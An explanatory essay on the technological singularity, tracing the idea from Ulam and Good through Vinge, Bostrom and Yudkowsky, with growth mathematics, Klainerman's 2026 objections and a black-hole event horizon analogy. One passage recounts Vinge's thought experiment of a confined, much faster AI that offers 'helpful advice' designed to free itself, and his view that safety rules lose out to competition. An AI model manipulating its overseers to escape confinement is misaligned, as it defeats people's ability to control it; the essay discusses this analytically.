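# The technological singularity, and whether it could already have happened unnoticed

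## What the word singularity means

The technological singularity is a supposed point or period at which technology, usually through minds more intelligent than people, changes human affairs so much that earlier ways of describing them stop working. Mathematicians, computer scientists and novelists have discussed the idea since the 1950s, mostly as something still to come. Some people now place it in the present or the past. Sam Altman, head of the AI company OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", and others have dated it to the industrial revolution. Whether any of them could be right depends largely on what they mean by the word, which covers several ideas.

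### A conversation and an argument

The word seems to have entered the subject through an obituary of John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who worked on game theory and early computers and died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. These changes seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs in their familiar form "could not continue".

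Ulam's report is a single sentence that gives no date or mechanism and doesn't mention intelligent machines. He did not say which of the two men used the word, though later writers usually attribute it to von Neumann. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, goes further and describes von Neumann as forecasting the event, whereas Ulam wrote only that the acceleration "gives the appearance of approaching" one. Just before that sentence, Ulam quoted von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in science, so the two may have been thinking about what people care about as much as about their machines. "Essential singularity" is also a technical term in complex analysis for a point near which a function behaves more wildly than if it simply grew without limit. Both men knew the term, but Ulam gave no hint that he meant it technically.

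Seven years later, the statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism. He opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined it as a machine that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design even better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

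Good's proviso that the machine be docile matters because nothing else in his argument makes it so. People often omit the proviso when they quote the passage. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009), for example, ends the quotation just before it. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who made the word "singularity" famous, kept it in his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), where he argued that superhuman intelligence would end the human era. Vinge also repeated Good's forecast that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

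Good thought the explosion would follow "unquestionably", and his logic holds up to a point. If the best machine that people can build is a better designer than they are, it should be able to design something better than itself. But this does not establish how large each improvement would be. If each were half the size of the one before, the improvements would continue for ever but never add up to more than twice the first. An explosion needs improvements that do not shrink in this way. Whether they shrink depends on how hard design becomes as the designs get better, which Good's definition of the machine does not specify.

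### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is undefined or otherwise not well-behaved. The function 1/x has one at x = 0, because its size grows without limit as x approaches zero and it has no value at zero. Whether a growing quantity reaches such a point depends on how its speed of growth relates to its size.

Take exponential growth first. Here the quantity x, which might be a population or a stock of knowledge, grows in proportion to itself:

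dx/dt = kx

The percentage rate of growth is always k. The solution is x = x₀e^(kt), where x₀ is the starting value, so x is finite at every date.

In the simplest kind of hyperbolic growth, x grows in proportion to its own square:

dx/dt = kx²

Now the percentage rate is kx, so it rises as x rises. Dividing both sides by x² and integrating gives

x = 1/(k(T − t)), with T = 1/(kx₀)

As t approaches T, the denominator shrinks toward zero and x goes to infinity. T is a finite date that can be calculated in advance from the starting value and k.

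Let x start at 1 and let k be 0.1 per year, so that both quantities begin by growing at 10% a year.

| Years elapsed | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.72 | no value |
| 100 | about 22,000 | no value |

The exponential quantity doubles every 6.9 years forever. The hyperbolic quantity takes five years to double the first time, two and a half years the second time, and one and a quarter the third. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, an infinite number of doublings fits into ten years.

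An exponential curve has no singularity in the mathematical sense, because it stays finite at every date. It has no other special date either, since the position of the "knee" where it appears to turn upwards depends on the scale of the graph. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose case rests on exponential curves in computing, therefore needs something besides the curve to pick out a year. He also describes a faster version, in which the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially, but that too stays finite at every date.

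Sandberg considers a quantity x that grows at a rate proportional to x raised to a power φ. The growth is exponential if φ is 1, but if φ is even slightly above 1, x reaches infinity in a finite time. In the example above, setting φ to 1.01 would make this take 1,000 years instead of ten.

One such equation comes from a model by the economist Michael Kremer, which Sandberg describes. In the model, population always rises to the limit that technology can feed, and technology improves faster when there are more people to invent things. Together, these assumptions make population grow at a rate proportional to the square of its size. Real population roughly followed a hyperbola for a time, then departed from it in the 1970s.

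The population had to depart from the formula eventually, since there cannot be infinitely many people. Sandberg seems right that a formula of this sort can describe growth well for a long while and still fail near its singularity, where some factor that the model omits takes over. The date T is then a sign of a coming change of regime. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, explained the word in much the same way, as a place where some regularity breaks down, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". He compared it with singularities in physics, such as those inside black holes, where the rules change and what lies beyond is harder to know.

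### Superintelligence

Most accounts of the singularity involve a superintelligence, now the usual name for something close to Good's ultraintelligent machine. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), defined it as an intellect that greatly exceeds even the most capable people in nearly every field, from social skills and general wisdom to creative work in science. Many later writers have followed him. By this definition, a chess program that beats every living player is not a superintelligence, because it is superhuman only at chess.

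Bostrom's definition of superintelligence allows for a digital computer, a network of computers or brain tissue grown in a laboratory. It also leaves open whether a superintelligence is conscious. But it excludes companies and the scientific community, even though they do things that no individual could. One reason he gave is that they are not intellects, which won't persuade anyone who believes an organisation can think. His other reason, which is easier to check, is that they do much worse than a single person in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

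### The claims inside the word

In a 1998 comment on Vinge, Bostrom complained that "the singularity" could refer to at least three distinct things, which he called verticality (extremely rapid technological change), superintelligence, and unpredictability. One could occur without another. Machines that build goods molecule by molecule might speed up industry enormously without superintelligence, and a superintelligence might arrive slowly and behave much as people expected. Vinge seemed to expect all three, but Bostrom could not tell which of them belonged to the definition. If rapid change and superintelligence both came but the aftermath proved predictable, people could say either that there had been no singularity or that there had been one and Vinge was partly mistaken about it. Bostrom thought this a purely verbal question, but worth settling so that people would not talk past one another.

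Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who has himself argued for an intelligence explosion, made a similar division nine years later. Yudkowsky (2007) sorted arguments instead of claims, which Bostrom had sorted, because he thought a school of thought needs premises and a conclusion as well as a definition. He gave each school a modest "core" claim and a bolder "strong" claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
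|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive. |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from the past. | Predicting a superhuman mind takes a mind at least as smart, so the future after its arrival is absolutely unpredictable. |
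| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence closes a loop. | Each improvement sets off more than one other, and the process runs far past human level before it meets physical limits. |

According to Yudkowsky, the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. Accelerating technology makes smarter minds possible sooner, smarter minds then speed up technology further, and a world containing new kinds of minds is likely to be strange. None of the core claims gives a definite rate of progress or a strict limit on what people can know, so there is little in them that could conflict.

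Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling in the power of computer chips, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to say what the world will be like in 2099. This contradicts the strong event horizon claim because the forecaster professes to know what superhuman minds will have done by then. It also contradicts the strong explosion claim, because human engineers thinking at the speed of neurons produced the curve, and progress would not follow it once the designers thought at the speed of transistors.

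Yudkowsky did not explain how the event horizon and the explosion conflict. The conflict is presumably that anyone who expects intelligence to climb until it meets physical limits has already predicted something about the time after superintelligence. It seems milder to me than the other conflicts suggest if "unpredictable" means only that the details are hidden, because a person can know that an avalanche will reach the valley without knowing where each stone will stop.

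The strong explosion claim also provides a way to quantify the gap in Good's argument. Yudkowsky compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction, which keeps going only if each fission causes, on average, more than one other. If each improvement in intelligence led to 0.9 further improvements of similar size, one improvement would lead to about ten in total, including itself, before the process died out. If each led to 1.1, the fiftieth round alone would add more than a hundred.

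Sandberg counts nine meanings in the literature, including an inflexion point, where growth along an S-shaped curve begins to slow. Eden finds that all careful accounts of a singularity in this century combine acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. This is tidier than a list of meanings, but anyone who accepts only two of the three parts still faces Bostrom's verbal question. According to AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, researchers on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) no longer use the word much.

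### Whether it could already have happened

If the singularity just means accelerating change, it has been going on for a very long time. Yudkowsky observes that change is faster today than it was 500 years ago, and was faster then than it was 5,000 years ago. In this sense the singularity is a process with no specific date, and no point on an exponential curve marks one.

No singularity has happened in the sense of something becoming infinite. If the word means that one long-standing pattern of growth gave way to another, it may have happened several times. The slowing of population growth in the 1970s would count, though hardly anyone means that by "the singularity". We may also have passed an inflexion point, which people would recognise only later, once growth had clearly slowed.

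Whether something is a superintelligence depends a good deal on what counts as an intellect. In a 1998 email discussion, *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, Vinge mentioned a gentle version of the singularity in which humanity and its machines grow together into a kind of larger organism. He recalled that a listener at an AI conference in 1982 thought this version had happened centuries ago. Under Bostrom's definition of superintelligence it had not, because a society does not count as an intellect. The listener and Bostrom could therefore disagree about whether the singularity had happened even if they agreed about all the historical events.

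An intelligence explosion occurs when improvements in intelligence produce enough further improvements to sustain the process. It could begin before any machine surpassed people in practically every field, or fail to begin afterwards if a superintelligence found its own design too hard to improve. An explosion might also have no clear starting date. Vinge allowed for a "soft takeoff", a transition lasting years whose beginning and end people might dispute.

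If the singularity is defined as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless, it is relative to the observer. Bostrom made this point in *Re: Black Goo* (1997), a mailing list message replying to someone who had used that definition. He said the singularity would not occur for him if he found a way to predict something meaningful about the future of intelligence, even if computing power were exploding around him. By that definition, the singularity could already have happened for one person but not for another living in the same year.

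## Vinge's argument that superhuman intelligence would end the human era

### From a magazine column to a NASA symposium

Vernor Vinge's first article on the singularity was an opinion column in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, a popular science magazine. He later called it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In the column, he predicted that people would soon create "intelligences greater than our own" and that the world would then pass "far beyond our understanding". The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) quotes both phrases in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* and traces today's warnings of human extinction to the column.

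In 1983, Vinge was more certain that the event would happen than how it would happen. He thought that nobody could yet predict the technical processes behind it, and that they were "not important" (Fisher and Severini, *Making AI Inevitable*, 2025). He said much more about them ten years later, as a keynote speaker at a NASA symposium on the technologies that space exploration would need over the next thousand years (NASA, *Vision 21*, 1993). His paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, opened with the forecast that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended".

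Fisher and Severini read the 1993 essay as an argument that the singularity is inevitable, which seems a little too strong. Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", and he devoted a long paragraph to reasons it might never happen.

### Four routes and a runaway

Vinge saw four ways technology might produce an intelligence greater than a person's. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network, together with its users, might wake up as a single superhuman entity. The connection between people and computers might become so close that the people would count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

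Having four routes made Vinge more confident, since any one of them would be enough. But he wrote that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, and in 2003 he added that the fourth does too, indirectly. A long halt in hardware progress would therefore have held back all four. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013) reprints the essay with the 2003 comment.

Vinge took the next step, runaway self-improvement, from I. J. Good and supported it with an analogy from evolution. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection does, because they can test a change only by living with the result. People can run through possibilities in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that machines running such simulations much faster still would be as great a break from the human past as humans were from other animals.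 They could also use that speed to create still more intelligent successors, each in less time than the last.

The analogy is better evidence for a large change than for a sudden one. The rise of humankind was quick by the standards of natural selection, but it still took many thousands of years. And if the model behind a simulation is wrong or incomplete, even a very fast mind has to wait for real results, such as a crop growing or a patient recovering.

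In 1993 Vinge also added the argument that competition would keep progress going even if every government were in "deadly fear" of the result. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so he expected a ban merely to ensure that someone else made the advance first.

Vinge also insisted that a superhuman machine would not be anyone's tool, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". He did not ask why anyone would race to build a machine that would not serve the winner, but his essay suggests an answer. Each advance before that machine does serve whoever makes it, and he thought that even the researchers might not know which advance would be the last.

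### Fast minds and different minds

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, agreed that superhuman machines were coming but thought people could confine them and use their results safely. Vinge replied by asking readers to imagine being shut in a house, with limited access to data, by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have about a year of thinking time for every half-minute that passed for the masters. Vinge had little doubt that, over years of thinking time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set the prisoner free.

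A confined machine that could send no messages might never escape, however long it had to think. But its masters built it because they wanted something from it, so they have to let some of its output through.

Vinge called a mind that resembles a human one but runs faster "weak superhumanity". He guessed it would burn out after a few weeks of outside time. At the speed he assumed, three weeks would give it more than 57,000 years of thought.

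"Strong superhumanity" is a different kind of mind, and Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what it would be like. To explain the difference, he imagined speeding up a dog's thinking enormously and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" Presumably it would not, because extra time wouldn't change the kind of mind the dog has. He added that cleverly rewiring the dog's mind before speeding it up might give a different result.

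This remark about rewiring suggests how weak superhumanity could lead to strong superhumanity. A fast human-like mind, unlike a fast dog, could study its own brain, and it might have thousands of years to work out a better design. Weak superhumanity might therefore be enough to start the runaway, though Vinge thought strong superhumanity was the better guide to the world that followed.

He also doubted that people could make such a mind safe by building rules into it. Rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and competition would favour the unrestricted one.

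Vinge thought the human era could end in extinction, but he found some of the alternatives more frightening, and compared them with the ways people treat animals. He thought a superhuman civilisation might still need minds of about human ability for particular jobs, and might build them with a one-sided dedication that would put a person "in a mental hospital in our era".

Vinge argued that the human era would end even if everything went well and people became their own successors, living for as long as the universe allowed. A mind that never grew would, after a few thousand years, look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person", so it would have to grow. He asked what fellow-feeling a mind that had grown great enough would have with the person it had been. He also expected strongly superhuman minds to copy and merge parts of themselves, which would leave little of the idea that each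 person is a separate and lasting self. His conclusion relies less on hostile machines than many later warnings about AI do.

### The dates and the signs

The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising results within thirty years. Vinge therefore gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In 2003 he still thought this range reasonable. The thirty-year period in his opening forecast ended in March 2023, but the wider range has four years left.

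The dates were based mostly on estimates of computer hardware. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers were ten to forty years from matching the computing power of a brain. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of it. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, so computers might be short by a factor of ten billion.

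If computing power doubled every eighteen months, it would close the first gap in about 15 years and the second in about 50. A ten-million-fold error in the estimate of the brain's power would then shift the date by only 35 years. The forecast is therefore less sensitive to that estimate than it looks, as long as the doubling continues. Vinge thought that if the larger gap was the true one, the doubling might stop before closing it, and the singularity might never come.

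He also listed symptoms that people should see as it approached. Automation would take over "higher and higher level jobs", truly productive work would belong to an ever smaller elite, and the old predictions of technological unemployment would finally come true. As of December 2026, the prediction about automation looks right, though mass unemployment has not followed. Klainerman, who doubts that a singularity is coming, writes that AI is increasingly able to automate writing, programming, research and professional judgement, which advanced education once seemed to protect.

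Vinge also expected ideas to spread ever faster, with even the most radical soon becoming commonplace. In an interview with Salon (1999), he recalled that in the early 1960s it was easy to have ideas that did not come true for 20 or 30 years. By 1993, he estimated that an idea took about eighteen months to enter the wider culture, though he conceded that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

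This is harder to check. In September 2026 the AI researcher Jacob Coxon publicly warned of a race toward self-improving superintelligence, and by Klainerman's account his posts received more than 170 million views within days. But views only measure attention, and Vinge's own idea took much longer to catch on. Sam Altman wrote that "We are past the event horizon" in June 2025, forty-two years after the *Omni* column. Vinge predicted that the singularity would become a commonplace notion before it happened, and the notion is now commonplace among the heads of AI companies.

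These signs are weak evidence for a singularity, because most of them would appear even without one. Better networks spread ideas faster whether or not a superhuman mind is coming, and automation could spread through most professions and then stop.

### Signs that it was not coming

Vinge's signs that a singularity would not happen are easier to test. In 1993 he wrote that if machines could not become intelligent, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate increasingly complex design work. The world would have very powerful computers, but nothing would ever "wake up". That world would probably look like a golden age, but progress would end there.

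Part of this happened on time. The clock speeds of ordinary processors stopped rising quickly around 2005, mainly because faster chips ran too hot. But manufacturers combined more processors to work in parallel, and the total computing power available for AI kept growing.

By 2003 Vinge thought he had missed the strongest argument against the singularity. People might have all the hardware they needed and still not know how to organise it. He offered a half-joking law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", in which the maximum possible effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness. Under this law, each thousandfold improvement in hardware adds the same amount to what software can do, so software would improve only linearly even if hardware improved exponentially.

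Vinge therefore recommended watching progress in large software projects and in applying ideas from biology to massively parallel computers. The second turned out to be a very good choice, because today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples and are loosely inspired by the brain. They run on huge numbers of processors in parallel.

Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, extended the software argument into an imagined history of the future. More and more ambitious projects would fail, some so badly that no amount of money could disguise it. Customers would stop wanting more powerful computers because nobody could use them properly. Manufacturers would slow down, and Moore's law would fail even though no physical barrier was in sight. Vinge called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and pictured elderly nerds in 2040 wandering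 around their retirement homes asking where the singularity was.

As of December 2026, the opposite has happened. Software that uses more hardware has increased demand for it. According to Klainerman, OpenAI's work on a single mathematical problem in 2026 reportedly used as many as 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing. This is strong evidence against the particular failure that Vinge described in 2007. It doesn't rule out a later failure, in which AI becomes extremely useful but stops improving before a runaway.

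Vinge's talk also covered what might come after the Age of Failed Dreams, over tens of thousands of years. He sketched three possibilities:

- In a return to the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, environmental stress adds to the danger and a war might destroy civilisation.
- In the "Golden Age", population falls peacefully, living standards rise everywhere, and people have time to try gentle experiments with how to live.
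- In the "Wheel of Time", disasters repeatedly knock civilisation down and people rebuild it.

Vinge found the Wheel of Time much more plausible than the Golden Age. Because humanity was running only one experiment, on one planet, he thought self-sufficient settlements away from Earth were its best hope of long-term survival. But he still considered the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the near future.

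### An arrival that surprises its makers

One passage in Vinge's 1993 essay bears on whether a singularity could happen unnoticed. He wrote that the triggering event would probably be unexpected, "perhaps even to the researchers involved". He imagined them protesting that all their earlier models had been catatonic and that they had only been "tweaking some parameters".

This passage describes a cause that nobody recognises in advance. Vinge expected the change to be faster than any earlier technical revolution, and his only analogy for what would follow a month or two later, or a day or two later, was the rise of humankind. On this account, even the researchers might not foresee the change, but they would hardly miss its consequences.

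The second passage leaves more room for an unnoticed arrival. Vinge called the use of computers and networks to make people more capable "intelligence amplification". He thought it an easier path to superhumanity than AI, because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". He added that in most cases its developers did not recognise it as intelligence amplification. Someone who builds a better search tool or file-sharing system thinks of it as a product, but in Vinge's view every such improvement in some sense raises people above their natural intelligence.

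Vinge thought the internet was the fastest-moving example and that it might "run us into the Singularity before anything else". *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the version of the essay published in the magazine *Whole Earth Review*, does not include that clause.

It is difficult to say when this path has led to superhuman intelligence. Vinge wrote only that users might "reasonably be considered" superhumanly intelligent, which leaves the date a matter of judgement. He also thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test. If such tests were enough to establish superhuman intelligence, it had arrived by 1993. Vinge did not draw this conclusion, presumably because no runaway had followed.

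Vinge's comments from 2003 make it more plausible that the singularity could have no clear beginning. A "hard takeoff" would give superhuman minds control within a few hundred hours, but a "soft takeoff" could last for decades, or perhaps more than a century. If a soft takeoff came through intelligence amplification, people could spend their whole lives in it, knowing about each useful invention but not seeing where the inventions were leading.

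### Klainerman's objection

In October 2026 Klainerman argued that AI had not begun the process Vinge described. He thinks the term "self-improvement" covers several quite different achievements. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, improved at chess and Go by playing against itself, but people designed the framework it learned in. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental programming system, rewrites parts of its own software and tests the changes on programming tasks, and some of these changes make it better at producing further changes. AlphaEvolve, also from DeepMind, has improved algorithms used to train the language model it runs on.

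Klainerman accepts that such systems can improve parts of their own learning process without people approving each change. But people still set the objectives and decide how to judge the results. He argues that improving components under human direction is "radically different" from a self-sustaining process, in which an AI system would keep improving without continuing human help, given only computing resources, power and access to data.

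He compares this with the attempt to make life from ordinary chemicals. Researchers have worked on that for some seventy years and have made real progress on the parts. In 2010 they used a synthetic bacterial genome to control an existing cell, and in 2026 researchers combined DNA copying with the production of the fatty molecules that form cell membranes. But nobody has assembled a living cell from nonliving components. Reactions that work alone can fail together. In one experiment Klainerman cites, adding another compound sharply reduced the reaction's yield. A self-improving AI might face the same difficulty if each part works well in its own test but the whole system can't keep itself going.

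Klainerman's other argument concerns objectives. Engineers train an AI system by adjusting it to reduce the value of a loss function, a formula that measures how far its output is from what they want. He asks, "What is the loss function for discovering algebra, calculus, evolution", or quantum mechanics? Great changes in science replace the existing framework for measuring success, so he doubts that a machine can make them by doing better within that framework. He leaves it to those who predict an intelligence explosion to explain how it could.

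Vinge allowed the improving system to include people. Two of his four routes to superhuman intelligence included computer users, and a third consisted of improving people themselves. Runaway improvement depends on whether the whole system, including its engineers, keeps getting better at improving itself. Competition gives the engineers a reason to stay and direct it.

But if people must still do a tenth of the work in each round of improvement, at their old speed and not in parallel with the machines, the rounds can never go more than ten times faster, however fast the machines become. A tenfold acceleration would be enormous, though still far short of Vinge's "blink of an eye". Klainerman's objection is therefore stronger against a sudden takeoff than against a slow one.

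The comparison with life also gives Vinge some support. Chemists who want to make a cell from scratch have to get every part working before anything is alive. AI researchers start with people and software that already work and change them a piece at a time, which is closer to what scientists did when they succeeded in putting a synthetic genome into an existing cell. Vinge made much the same point when he said that the hardest problems of development had already been solved in humans. This does not show that AI can do without people, but it weakens the inference from seventy years of failure in chemistry.

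Natural selection had no loss function for general relativity, but by favouring creatures that left more descendants, it eventually produced a brain that could discover the theory. An objective can therefore lead to discoveries that it does not specify, provided that general ability helps to meet it. A search also does not need a smooth path from Newton to Einstein if it can propose a new theory outright and then check whether it explains more.

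Klainerman could answer that natural selection took billions of years and had the whole living world to work with, while an AI system searches within limits set by its designers. He could also say that judging a new theory is often the hard part. Copernicus's sun-centred system did not predict the planets' positions much better than the old one, so a simple test of accuracy might have rejected it. Evolution shows that a process with a blunt objective can produce new ways of thinking, but gives no reason to expect them quickly. AI's solutions to long-open mathematical problems in 2026, many of which Klainerman accepts as correct, do not settle whether AI can produce new ways of thinking either, because people had already stated the problems and a proof can be checked by agreed rules.

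## The event horizon comparison and the limits of prediction

Vinge expected the world after superhuman intelligence to arrive quickly and be hard to understand. In his 1983 *Omni* column, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he called the change "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He had first met this difficulty in his fiction. When he tried to write about the first human with amplified intelligence, the editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on a website about AI alignment and mathematics, opens with Vinge's account of that letter. By 1983 he thought a story set more than a century ahead needed an intervening nuclear war to keep its world intelligible.

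In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, a black hole has a singularity at its centre, where the theory stops working. The event horizon around it is a boundary that nothing, not even light, can cross outwards. Vinge's comparison was with the centre, but later speakers used the event horizon instead. The writer Stewart Brand (1999), in *The Singularity*, said people were already treating whatever lay "beyond the imagined event horizon" as unknowable. Yudkowsky named Vinge's school of thought after the event horizon, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk have both used the phrase "event horizon" about the present.

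Comparing the technological singularity to a black hole's event horizon implies more than comparing it to the centre. People outside the horizon cannot see past it, which is close to what Vinge meant. But nobody who crosses it can return, and a traveller may cross it without feeling anything. Any one of these properties could hold for technology without the others. For example, a technological change could be irreversible but still predictable.

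### Falling in

A black hole of mass M that does not rotate has its horizon at the radius

r = 2GM/c²

where G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. This comes to about three kilometres for each solar mass (the mass of the Sun).

What a traveller feels there depends on tides. Gravity pulls harder on the end of a body nearer the hole, so it stretches the body. For a body of length L pointing at the hole, the difference in acceleration between its ends is about 2GML/r³. Putting in the horizon radius for r gives

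stretching at the horizon = Lc⁶/(4G²M²)

The mass is squared and on the bottom, so a black hole ten times heavier has tides at its horizon a hundred times weaker. For a body two metres long:

| Mass of black hole (Suns) | Horizon radius | Stretching at the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 km | about 2 × 10⁸ m/s² |
| 46,000 | 140,000 km | about 10 m/s² |
| 4.3 million | 13 million km | about 0.001 m/s² |

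The first figure is about twenty million times the Earth's surface gravity, and an astronaut would die well before reaching the horizon. The second is about equal to the Earth's surface gravity. The third, for a black hole like the one at the centre of the Milky Way, is far too small to feel.

A NASA simulation shows a camera falling into a black hole of this third size. Starting 640 million kilometres away, the camera takes about three hours to reach the horizon, and tides tear it apart 12.8 seconds later. By then it is 128,000 kilometres from the centre, and the stretching is about a million times as strong as it was at the horizon. Someone watching from far away would not see it torn apart, because its image would slow down and seem to freeze just short of the horizon.

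Inside the horizon, every possible path leads closer to the centre, much as every path outside leads to a later time. *No Way Back* (Lewis and Kwan, 2007) shows that a powerful rocket could delay a traveller's arrival at the centre, contrary to a popular belief that struggling only brings the end sooner. A traveller who fell from rest at a great distance would have about 28 seconds between the horizon and the centre of a black hole of 4.3 million solar masses. Firing the rocket for the right length of time could extend this towards a maximum of about 67 seconds, but firing it for too long would shorten it again. NASA's camera has less time because it spirals in.

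### A boundary that depends on the future

These calculations assume a black hole that never changes. If matter is still falling in, the event horizon is much harder to locate. It encloses the region from which light will never escape, so its position depends on what happens in the future.

Matt Visser (2014), in *Physical observability of horizons*, shows how strange this is with a thought experiment. A laboratory of radius R collects data for a time T. Around it is a thin spherical shell of dust with total mass M. A spherical shell exerts no gravitational pull on anything inside it, so the scientists measure flat, empty space. Meanwhile the shell is collapsing, and it shrinks to its own horizon radius just as they finish work. If

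2GM/c² > R + cT

the laboratory was inside an event horizon for the whole experiment. A flash of light leaving the laboratory's edge at the very start would be at a distance of R + cT from the centre when the experiment ended. That is still short of the horizon radius, so the light would be trapped. For an hour's work in a room-sized laboratory, the shell would need about 370 million times the mass of the Sun, which is within the range of known black holes.

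No instrument in the laboratory could have revealed that it was inside an event horizon. If something had blown the shell apart in time, the instruments would have given the same readings, but the laboratory would never have been inside a horizon. *Black-to-White Hole Scenario* (2020) illustrates this by saying that "an event horizon may well be forming right now across this page". *From mindless mathematics to thinking meat?* (2017) concludes that event horizons are "simply not physics" in Karl Popper's sense, since no observation could refute a claim that one is present.

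Visser prefers the apparent horizon, roughly the surface where light aimed outwards has, for the moment, stopped spreading outwards. Observers in a laboratory of finite size can detect one by measuring tides and the angle at which "vertical" lines converge. The apparent and event horizons coincide if the black hole never changes, so textbooks can treat them as one. Astronomers have good evidence of matter falling through some sort of one-way surface, but Visser points out that they can't tell from this whether the surface is an event horizon.

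### Hidden but predictable

Nobody outside a black hole can see past its horizon, yet physicists know a good deal about what happens inside. Lewis and Kwan calculated how long a traveller would survive there, and NASA illustrated what the traveller would see. General relativity still applies at the horizon and fails only at the centre.

Vinge's original image, the centre of a black hole, suits his claim better than the event horizon does. In his 1998 published replies to critics, he wrote that he had partly wanted the word "singularity" to convey a "prediction horizon", but the breakdown of familiar rules that he had in mind happens at the centre. Taken literally, the event horizon comparison implies a future that people cannot see but that still follows the rules they already know.

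The comparison also fails on causation. Nothing inside a black hole's event horizon can affect anything outside, so nobody outside can see in. A superintelligence could affect the world around it by building things, curing diseases and trying to explain itself. If people still failed to understand it, the cause would be the limits of their own understanding, which relativity does not address.

### The chess argument

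The event horizon thesis, the claim that people cannot predict what happens after superintelligence arrives, therefore needs its own argument. *Event Horizon Thesis*, a page by steven0461 in the LessWrong forum's reference section, gives the usual one, which is that anyone who could always predict what a superintelligence would do would be a superintelligence too. Arbital uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A spectator who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play that move in their own game, and so play as well as Deep Blue. To build a program that played better than they did, Deep Blue's programmers had to give up the ability to predict its moves.

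This seems right, but it depends on the word "always". A weak player can predict many of a strong player's moves, such as an obvious recapture or the only legal way out of check. The argument also applies only to unaided prediction. Someone with a copy of the program could predict its moves by running it, but could then also use it to play at a superhuman level.

The more important distinction is between predicting a program's moves and predicting the result. Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew it would try to win and had good reason to expect it to succeed. Arbital calls this "Vingean uncertainty". As a program improves, an observer becomes less confident about exactly what it will do and more confident about the outcome.

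A spectator can know more about the result of a game than about the moves that lead to it. Arbital explains this by comparing Deep Blue with an imaginary program, RandomBlue. At each turn, the spectator assigns a probability to every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random with those probabilities. The spectator's forecast for the next move is therefore the same for both programs, but the forecasts for the result are very different. If the spectator always gives the move Deep Blue would choose a probability of one half, RandomBlue would match Deep Blue for forty moves in a row in about one game in a trillion. In nearly all the others, it would eventually play a worse move.

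If Deep Blue plays a move that its opponent thought unlikely, the opponent should expect to do worse, because Deep Blue has probably found something good. If RandomBlue plays the same move, the opponent should expect to do better, because a move chosen at random is probably bad. The opponent therefore believes that Deep Blue chooses moves for a reason, which no list of probabilities for its next move could contain.

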